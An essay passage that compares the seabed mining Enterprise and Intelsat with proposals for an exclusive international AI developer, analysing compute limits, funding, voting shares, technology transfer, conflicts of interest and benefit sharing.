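*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping dangerous AI development altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

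The full 2025 version of *An International Agreement* contains a draft treaty in which the two countries form the initial Executive Council. They can act only by consensus, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues centralize only the functions they think cannot be left to individual states, such as setting the limits, and developing AI is not among them. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Their plan resembles the 1969 seabed moratorium resolution with inspectors and penalties added.

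### Comparing the two bodies

Writers on AI governance seldom mention the seabed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that scholars have used for international AI institutions. The list includes bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, but none for the seabed. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review of proposals, groups MAGIC with joint research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. It mentions the Convention in a list of international courts, because the Convention created a tribunal.

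In his lecture *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2024) listed the Convention's mining rules as a case of international lawyers who "jump the gun" on technology. His other examples were a 1950s debate about a treaty for the centre of the Earth and plans to govern weather control. Maas thought AI was different because transformative systems were near or already here. No detailed comparison between the Enterprise and an exclusive AI developer seems to have been published, so the one below is new.

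| Feature | The Enterprise | An exclusive AI developer | Effect on creating the AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for exclusive rights | Sharing wealth | Preventing catastrophe | Easier, if governments believe in the danger |
| Rivalry | Each nodule goes to one miner | Copies of a model cost almost nothing | Harder, because companies need no protected site |
| Industry | None yet | Large companies with paying customers | Harder |
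| Technology | A few firms with unproven equipment | A few firms with working models | Easier to start, if the firms cooperate |
| Capital | Hundreds of millions of dollars in the 1970s | Perhaps a trillion dollars | Harder |
| Location | Fixed sites outside every country | Data centres inside countries, and work that can move | Mixed |
| Speed | Decades of delay changed little | A few years change a great deal | Harder |

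How complete exclusive rights need to be depends on the reason for them. If one seabed miner in ten stays outside the system, the international body loses about a tenth of the wealth. If one AI developer in ten stays outside and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, everybody faces that 20 per cent risk, however well the other nine behave. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want a complete ban on outside development. MacAskill's main aim could be met with less than a complete ban. He mainly wants the project to have a long enough lead to pause for a few months at a time at a critical point, and outsiders would not prevent this if they were far enough behind.

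Fear of a catastrophe should also make agreement easier. Developing countries were asking industrialized ones to give up wealth for others' benefit, whereas a country that helps to prevent an AI catastrophe also protects itself. But governments have to believe in the danger first, and Scher and colleagues thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The danger also doesn't justify a single developer by itself, because a halt would address the danger without an operator. Similarly, the common heritage principle did not require an international miner.

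### What companies would want from it

Seabed miners needed an exclusive right to a site, because once one company raises a nodule, no other company can. Even governments that disliked the Convention had a reason to want some system of exclusive sites. An AI company does not need such a right, because ordinary property law protects its models. A competitor that trains a similar model may take its customers, but does not use up anything the company needs for its own model. I think this is the biggest obstacle to creating an exclusive AI developer, because the body would take a great deal from the leading companies and has little to offer them.

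Exclusive rights would also solve a different problem in AI than in seabed mining. Agafonow and Pérez (2026) call AGI an "additive" tragedy of the commons, not a "subtractive" one. In a subtractive tragedy, people take too much out of a shared resource, as shepherds do when they overgraze a common pasture. In an additive one, they put something harmful into it, as polluters do. An exclusive miner keeps others from taking the nodules, while an exclusive AI developer is supposed to keep others from adding to a shared danger.

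Copying makes the benefits of AI easier to share. If MAGIC discovered a cancer treatment, it could give the knowledge to every member at almost no extra cost, so members would not need a formula for dividing it, such as one based on the square root of population. They would still need a formula for money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three things that countries could share: resources, access to AI, and profits. Access to a model has no close equivalent on the seabed, where a tonne of nickel that goes to one country cannot also go to another. But copying also makes the theft of a model much worse than the theft of a cargo of nodules, because the thief can run the model as often as their computers allow.

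The AI proposal closest to the Enterprise's original purpose may be the "Frontier AI Collaborative" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues. It would pool money from governments, acquire or develop AI systems, and distribute them to people the market serves badly, none of which requires a monopoly.

### An industry that already exists

Nobody had a seabed mining business to lose in 1982, and the Kleinman Center's *Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance* describes commercial mining as still speculative. In December 2026, by contrast, the strongest public AI models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and more than a billion people used AI. An exclusive developer would take over these companies' most important work. MacAskill would offer them contracts and let them buy shares, but Bostrom doubts that contract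 work would appeal to firms that can pursue AGI on their own.

An international AI developer would also benefit from the existing industry. Unlike the Enterprise, it could hire companies whose technology already works and sell to customers who already pay for AI.

A few firms in rich countries hold the technology for both seabed mining and AI, but the AI industry depends on more countries. According to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), chipmaking relies on two currently irreplaceable companies, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. MacAskill chose several founders because they supply essential parts of the chip supply chain. Together they could threaten to withhold machines or chips if the United States went ahead alone. Taiwan is not among the founders because MacAskill hopes that China will join later. Developing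 countries had no comparable power over mining technology in the 1970s, and most have none over AI today.

An exclusive AI developer would cost much more than a mine. Staats's highest estimate for opening a mine site, $600 million in 1975, is about $3.6 billion in today's money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If founders paid for such a run in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion between them. Countries in good standing would apparently receive their 10 per cent free, so someone else would have to cover that $100 billion. Private investors might do so, an option the Enterprise never really had.

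Models close to the frontier may need far less computing power than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lower costs would make an international project easier to fund, but they would also make outsiders harder to stop. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is 250 times what DeepSeek-R1 used, so an outsider could train a much larger model without permission. The draft treaty allows the project to lower the limit, but the project would first have to recognize that the limit was too high.

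### Work that can move

A mining ship has to stay near its nodule site, whereas an AI company can move a training run to any data centre with enough chips. But every data centre on land is inside some country, with police and courts that can enforce a ban, and nobody could defend a training run there as a freedom of the high seas. Being inside a country makes a ban easier to enforce once states have agreed to it, but it also makes agreement harder. The Convention restricted what states and companies did in a part of the world that no country owned, whereas an exclusive AI developer would need each government to forbid a profitable activity on its own territory.

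For now, large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which governments can count. The 16-chip limit in the plan by Scher and colleagues is an example. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically use about half of that capacity, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the plan makes training illegal.

Better algorithms weaken this kind of control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. Over nine years, the length of the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, that would compound to a factor of about 20,000, and the 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than two hours. The trend may well not last that long, but progress can also come in sudden jumps, so negotiators could not count on much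 warning. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. At the same threefold rate, their October 2023 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²² by October 2026 to keep out the same models. Repeated cuts would bring more and more ordinary computing under control. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms instead, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The Authority never faced this choice, because no advance in mining was going to let someone raise nodules with a small, ordinary boat.

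Delay also did less harm in the seabed negotiations than it might in negotiations over AI. Governments took 27 years to get from Pardo's speech to the 1994 Agreement, and the nodules were still on the seabed. If AI negotiations took even a tenth of that time, companies could build the systems under discussion before the talks ended. MacAskill therefore suggests an interim treaty among a few countries, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

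### A body that did operate

MacAskill took this idea from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built and ran a global satellite network. MacAskill and Hadshar recount Intelsat's history and favour the organization as a model for AI.

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite system, which would mainly have linked rich countries. The US government wanted a global one, partly for a victory in the space race and partly to reach developing countries before they became communist. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers got half of its shares, so the existing industry had a stake in the new body. The United States chose not to negotiate through the UN because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand equal votes. It signed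 interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964.

Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the interim terms guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, 8.5 per cent was enough if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. On the Enterprise's Governing Board, every member would have had one vote, however much their country paid.

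Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the service they used and earned a return on their investment. COMSAT managed the system and bought the technology from outside companies through competitive contracts, and members got free access to the resulting inventions and technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after its founding agreements were signed, and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The Enterprise, by contrast, still had only two staff members and no mine 32 years after the Convention entered into force.

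American control of Intelsat did not last. The permanent agreements of 1973 limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat took over management from COMSAT by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate systems.

Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite communications lasted for more than a decade, and it probably depended as much on control over launches as on the agreements. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch communications satellites at first, and in 1965 the US government banned launches of Intelsat's rivals from American soil. The Soviet system, Intersputnik, stayed small. Europe got its own launcher in 1979, and a European regional system launched its first satellite in 1983. Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the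 telephone traffic in the 1990s. Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001, and according to Bostrom it was publicly traded from 2013 to 2020.

### Design or circumstances?

Private companies offer a rough test of why Intelsat and the Enterprise turned out so differently. AT&T was ready to build satellites before Intelsat existed, while the four mining consortia with American licences never opened a mine, although legal doubts may have been part of the reason. This suggests that circumstances largely explain why the world got satellites but not seabed mines. With nine founders, weighted votes and an American majority, the Enterprise would probably have had money for ships and surveys, but it would still have needed nodules worth mining.

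The design mattered more for who took part. The United States paid into a satellite body that it controlled and refused to join a seabed body in which it had no guaranteed Council seat. If its partners had insisted on equal votes in 1964, the United States could probably have gone ahead without them, since COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. Intelsat's voting rules gave the allies a share in an industry that would have developed anyway, and gave the United States the partners it needed for ground stations and radio frequencies.

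But governments could not choose freely between the two designs. In 1964 the United States could start with a few allies and let other states join later. At the seabed negotiations it faced about 150 states, and it wanted their agreement on navigation as well as mining. A small founding group with weighted votes was hardly an option there, even if the American negotiators would have preferred one.

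AI today looks more like satellites in 1964 than like nodules in 1982. The technology works, customers pay for it, and American companies lead. But two differences make Intelsat a weaker precedent than it first appears. First, governments had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies now own the leading AI models and most of the chips. Second, Intelsat could succeed without remaining exclusive. It had built its network by the time rivals came, and the competition forced it to lower its prices. MAGIC's founders could not welcome competitors, because MAGIC's purpose would be to prevent anyone else from building advanced AI.

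## What would the Enterprise's failures mean for an AI developer?

Nobody has made money from the deep seabed, but the Enterprise had six other weaknesses that would have hurt it even in a profitable industry. An exclusive AI developer could share any of them. Neither MAGIC nor MacAskill's project addresses all six, though MacAskill's design avoids some of the Convention's mistakes.

### Money that members can withhold

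The Enterprise lost its capital because the richest states never accepted the duty to lend it money, and in 1994 governments agreed to cancel that duty.

MAGIC has no budget. In MacAskill's design for Forethought, the founders invest in proportion to their equity and earn a return, as Intelsat's members did. The project sells more shares in stages to pay for successive training runs. This gives governments a better reason to pay than the Enterprise's interest-free loans did, but they would have to decide again whether to invest before each run. MacAskill thinks it might be politically hard to put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. The American share of a $10 trillion run would be $5.2 trillion, about a sixth of annual US GDP. Congress could pay for one run and refuse the next, after the other members had given up their own frontier programmes.

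Members should therefore probably pay before anyone has to stop training, because a country gives something up as soon as it bans frontier AI, but not when it only pledges money for a later training run. The founders could put the cost of the first run into an account that none of them can draw on alone before the bans start.

The Enterprise was asking for something close to a gift, whereas investors in AI expect a profit. They should not need to be held to a promise to pay as long as the project aims for profit. But MacAskill also wants it to be able to pause for months at a time and to favour less lucrative uses of AI. Investors would be most tempted to withhold the next payment during such a pause.

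### Technology that companies want to keep

The 1982 Convention would have made mining companies sell their technology to the Enterprise, a future competitor, and industrialized states took the companies' side. Garrison, in *Lessons for a pandemic preparedness treaty from previous successes and failures*, adds that the companies seem to have had a lot of political influence, and that governments worried about adversaries getting equipment with military uses. A 2021 study by Ning, which Garrison cites, found that under the weaker 1994 rules the Authority had trained people but had in practice ignored technology transfer.

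AI companies have at least as much reason to refuse, because their models and methods are most of what they own. A company can support limits on every AI developer without wanting to hand over its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up.

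An international developer could get the technology in four ways:

| Method | What the company gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forced transfer | A price it did not choose, or nothing | The company lobbies its government to stay out |
| Purchase | A price it accepts | The price has to cover the profits it expects from future AI |
| Contract | Fees and larger training runs | The project depends on the contractor's staff |
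| Equity | Part of the project's profits | The shares lose value if the project is slow or cautious |

MAGIC comes closest to forced transfer. It would ban the companies' frontier work, but the proposal does not explain how MAGIC would get their models or whether it would compensate them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's exclusive resources and reputation to attract the best researchers, who would sign non-compete clauses and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

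MacAskill combines contracts with equity. Hiring a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is probably the quickest way to start, but the Soviet objection of the 1970s applies, because an international body with a legal monopoly and no technology may have to accept its contractors' terms. In a footnote to a second posting of the design, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill suggests that Taiwan could get shares at a reduced rate in exchange for providing chip factories. Offering a company a similar deal for its models might reduce this problem.

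The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that technology transfer under a treaty can work if someone pays for it. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries needed substitutes, so in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, including patents, designs and royalties. The fund began with $160 million for 1991–1993 and had $500 million for 2018–2020. According to Garrison, some companies gave away their know-how or let others use their patents for free, and nearly all the rest were content with payment. The Reagan administration, which had refused the seabed terms, supported the Protocol.

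Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Protocol as a precedent for MAGIC. It is a good precedent for banning a dangerous product, but a weaker one for giving all development to one body. Most of the substitutes for CFCs had more than one supplier, and some were too old to be under patent. A chemical company could stop selling CFCs and sell something else to the same customers, while an AI company would have to stop developing frontier AI altogether. The Protocol also spread the new technology to as many factories as possible, whereas MAGIC would keep its technology in one secure place. The sums were also small, and the fund's budget for 2018–2020 would pay for only one two-thousandth of a $1 trillion training run.

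However, governments might not need the companies' consent. A state can ban frontier training on its territory and take over a company's data centres if it has to. The mining companies could withhold their consent because their governments agreed with them, but a government that was frightened enough of private AI might not side with the AI companies. Even that government would need willing engineers, so it would probably still have to offer them and their employers something.

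### Votes and the power to block

The 1982 treaty did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Council, and the United States refused to join. Most AI proposals start by giving power to the states whose consent they need. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would govern alone at first and might later admit other states with particular leverage over AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends fixed voting power for each country in the founding coalition, and rejects both one vote per country and one vote per person.

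Votes in MacAskill's design follow equity. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them, 10 per cent is given free to countries in good standing, and 23 per cent is for sale. Shares owned by companies or individuals carry no votes. It is unclear whether the free shares do, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The table assumes that unsold shares carry no votes and that the free shares all go to countries outside the founding group.

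| Share of votes | Countries buy the whole 23% | Companies buy it, or nobody has yet | As before, and free shares have no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| Countries with free shares | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| Countries that bought shares | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? | No | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States has one in every column, so it can pass or block any of them alone.

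Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If countries buy all the shares on sale, the United States will be 14.7 points short of two-thirds and will need allies to pass one. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, which is just enough, so all the other countries combined, with 33 per cent, are a third of a point short of being able to block them.

If companies buy most of the shares, the United States could pass two-thirds of the votes by itself. This would happen once companies owned 22 of the 23 points, or 12 if the free shares have no votes. The United States would also have more than two-thirds at the start, before the project had sold any shares, when some of the most important choices would come up, including which company to hire and what values to give the AI.

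The smaller founders' main protection is therefore the second condition in MacAskill's main text, which requires six of the nine founders to consent to a major decision. Any four founders can then block one, even though four of the smaller founders would own only 7.5 per cent of the equity if all eight had equal shares. The draft treaty leaves this condition out. Without it, the smaller founders could not block anything in the last two columns, and the project would be an American one with foreign investors.

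MacAskill also proposes physical checks. The project would encrypt its models and divide the key among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock a model. This protects a stored copy better than a model already running in an American data centre, since a computer has to decrypt a model to use it. The founders would also have switches for shutting down data centres, though MacAskill admits in a footnote that the United States might not accept them. In a milder version, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

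The Authority's Council spreads the power to block more widely. Three members of any four-member chamber can block a decision, and so can a majority of the developing states' chamber. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a paper from the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that one or two countries could decide a small chamber's vote if others were absent or abstained. Developing countries would have no equivalent power to block in MacAskill's project. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so its free shares would be about 0.9 per cent of the equity. Those shares would not give it a seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1 per cent of the investment.

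The United States got its guaranteed seat in 1994 and still stayed out, so the seabed history does not prove that better voting rules bring a leading state in. The formal rules may also matter less than they seem to. U4 reports that the Authority has never held a vote on any regulatory, legal, policy or contractual matter, because its members prefer consensus. States with few votes can have a lot of influence in a body that works by consensus, and even a state with many votes can find it hard to get a decision. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, lists the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI nations among the problems that still need work.

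### Capable states that stay outside

The Convention left the United States free to stay out and offer companies its own mining permits. China would be the most important outsider for a US-led AI developer.

MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would not accept that. If China stopped training frontier models, it would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity free, because it has about 17 per cent of the world's population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year, China would receive about $900 million, or 65 cents per person. It could also buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes and could not block a major decision.

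Few governments would give up their own frontier AI for that. The other benefits might be worth more to China: access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. However, China would have to trust a US-controlled project to keep that promise.

Countries that dislike these terms may also have an alternative. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts it with Western clubs that require members to share certain values. A state could join the Chinese organization without accepting any particular political model. The organization would be a forum for cooperation, and even without building AI itself, it could attract governments that an American-led project had offered a combined 10 per cent of its equity.

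If a capable state stays outside, the other states' bans may do harm. They would slow every developer in those states except the project, which could itself be slow, while the outsider carried on. Scher and colleagues avoid this by making China and the United States equal partners from the start, but either could then block the other. MacAskill accepts that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a UN project would be, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

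But an AI outsider is easier to pressure than a seabed miner. The Authority controls nothing that The Metals Company needs for an American permit, whereas the founders of MacAskill's project control much of the supply chain for advanced chips. By cutting off an outsider's supply, they could slow it down a great deal until it could make good chips itself. This would also give it a strong reason to learn how, so the pressure might work best in the first few years.

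### A start that depends on someone else

The Enterprise can become independent only after another party's mine or joint-venture offer brings the question before the Council and the Council agrees. Under the UN General Assembly text, if the Council does nothing, a contractor's recommended plan normally passes after 60 days, but the Enterprise does not become independent.

MAGIC would have a similar problem, because its researchers would have to stop and wait for a breakthrough if they could not prove that their first models were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not define the proof or say who would accept it. A member that wanted to delay the project could therefore keep asking for more evidence, and a member in a hurry could argue that the evidence was good enough.

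MacAskill's project would depend on a longer chain of decisions than the Enterprise did. A few democracies would first need to form a coalition, the United States would have to agree to terms with them, other countries would have to join, and at least one leading AI company would have to take the contract. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, which would start the five-year limit on the interim treaty. Choosing the experts could become a political fight, because their decision could determine when the United States had to renegotiate its majority.

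Drafters of an AI treaty could learn from the difference between the two seabed rules by naming the body that decides whether the developer may start, giving it a deadline, and stating what happens if it misses the deadline. The default could be permission to begin for a commercial project, but it would have to be refusal for a safety project.

This is also where the comparison with the Enterprise is weakest. The Enterprise's inaction left the countries it was meant to benefit with nothing, whereas MAGIC could achieve its main purpose without building anything, as long as the ban on outside development held. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the bans to come first, as national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries. But a ban may not last if people are waiting for benefits that never arrive. Scher and colleagues list a monitored global project among the conditions for ending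 the halt they propose, so a project that never started could prolong it.

### One body that both regulates and competes

The Authority awards contracts, supervises contractors and owns the Enterprise, which may one day compete with those contractors. Its secretariat already faced this conflict of interest in 2013, when it would have had to negotiate with Nautilus on the Enterprise's behalf.

According to U4, the same organs of the Authority make the rules, award the contracts, enforce them and manage the money. In 2025, nine countries sat on all of the Authority's decision-making and advisory bodies while also holding or sponsoring contracts. In 2022, the president of the Council also headed a contractor. The Authority expects mining revenue to fund it eventually, which gives its members a financial reason to approve mines. One of U4's recommendations is that the Enterprise follow the OECD's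 guidelines for state-owned companies.

MacAskill's project would combine even more roles. It would build the most advanced AI and sell access to it. It would also decide who else may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, change that limit, judge which countries are in good standing, and enforce the treaty. If a company in a member country asked to train a model above the limit, the project would have a commercial reason to refuse, because the company might become a competitor. The company might not be able to tell whether a refusal was for commercial or safety reasons.

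The project would also judge its own safety. Its members would agree on a policy for how to proceed as models become more capable, but they would also profit from going faster. Even a complete monopoly, with no competitors to license, would have this conflict. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A small country would find it hard to challenge such a body if nobody independent had inspected its work.

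A separate inspectorate with its own budget and staff and no share of the profits would help. Many governments might find this easier to support than an international developer. As Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a monitoring agency and an outside auditor as possible additions to MAGIC.

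One reason for caution is that the Enterprise has never operated, so its history shows a conflict of interest on paper but very little about how much harm that conflict does. Another is that separating the regulator from the developer creates a security risk in AI that it does not create in mining. Inspectors would need access to models that the project was trying to keep secret, and each additional person with access would make a theft more likely. That risk may be worth accepting, since the alternative is to trust the project's own account of its safety.

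### Promising gains before anyone knows their value

Governments that give up AI development will want to know what they get in return. The seabed negotiators promised to share an unknown sum, and the Authority's members are still arguing over the formula. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) discusses which promises are possible for AI.

A percentage of AI profits is the easiest thing to promise poor countries, because it adjusts to whatever the profits turn out to be. They might be zero or enormous, so nobody can sensibly promise a country a fixed sum such as $1 billion a year. Dennis and colleagues describe the "Windfall Clause", a 2019 proposal under which companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. The commitment costs little while such profits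 are unlikely, so a company may be willing to sign it, but may want to get out of it later if they become likely. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this structure to attract investors.

Governments break promises of this kind too. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of their national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. A legally binding share would be safer than a pledge, and stock that a country already owns would be safer still. Dennis and colleagues mention a public fund that would buy stakes in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund would be worth most if AI companies became very profitable, which is presumably also when AI would most disrupt other countries' economies.

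A developer can provide access to AI before it makes a profit, and doing so costs it much less than the access is worth to the user. Still, in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, so low prices would not have helped them much. Dennis and colleagues also warn that providing access can spread dangerous models. A developer can limit or cut off a user who reaches the model over the internet, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

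The developer could also share resources such as chips, data and training, which would most benefit countries that want to build their own AI. But an exclusive developer could hardly share them on a large scale, because its purpose is to stop other countries from building advanced AI. It could still help those countries develop small or specialized systems.

This leaves access as the most practical early promise, with a fixed percentage of profits to follow. But the developer can put pressure on countries by threatening to withdraw access, which is a serious threat to a country that has closed its own AI programme and relies on the project's models. Dennis and colleagues note that a broken promise could leave such a country more dependent than before. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, two-thirds of the votes are enough to remove a country's good standing, and with it the free equity, the access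 and all AI-related trade. If companies had bought the shares on sale, the United States could do this alone.

Recipients could ask for an independent court to decide whether a country had broken the rules, and for the country to keep its access while the case went on. They could also ask for the treaty to make the free shares permanent, so that a country might lose future benefits but not what it already owned. MacAskill makes the benefits conditional so that the project can punish a country that secretly trains a frontier model, and these protections would weaken that power.

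### What the leading states would ask to remove

In 1994 the industrialized states accepted the Enterprise after negotiators removed the money and the technology that made it valuable to developing countries. The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the United States likes MacAskill's project in general but asks for three changes. It wants to remove the switches that let foreign leaders turn off American data centres, drop the rule that lets four small allies block a decision, and be able to withdraw access from hostile countries without going to court. Each request is understandable for a country that supplies half of the money and most of the technology. But if the other countries agree to all three, they will have closed their own programmes in exchange for a minority stake in an American one.

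Countries outside the founding group might still prefer 10 per cent of the equity to having no treaty, since they would get nothing if the United States built AGI alone. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Developing countries faced a similar choice in 1994 and accepted the agreement.

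How bad the exchange is depends on what the other countries wanted. If they mainly wanted to avoid a catastrophe, they could accept few votes and little money, as long as the AI project was careful. Developing countries could not have made a similar concession over the Enterprise, because they wanted its profits and technology. But countries with neither votes nor inspectors could not check whether the AI project was careful, so it would be safer for them to give up money than inspection.

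The smaller founders would also need to get their vetoes and inspectors into the first treaty, because their threats will be much weaker once the project has its chips and a large lead. Before they sign, they can threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, sell them to China, or start a rival project, as Europeans did with Airbus when they did not want to depend on American aircraft. MacAskill thinks these threats would hardly need to be credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions anyway. That also means the threats may be too weak to win more than the modest checks in the design.
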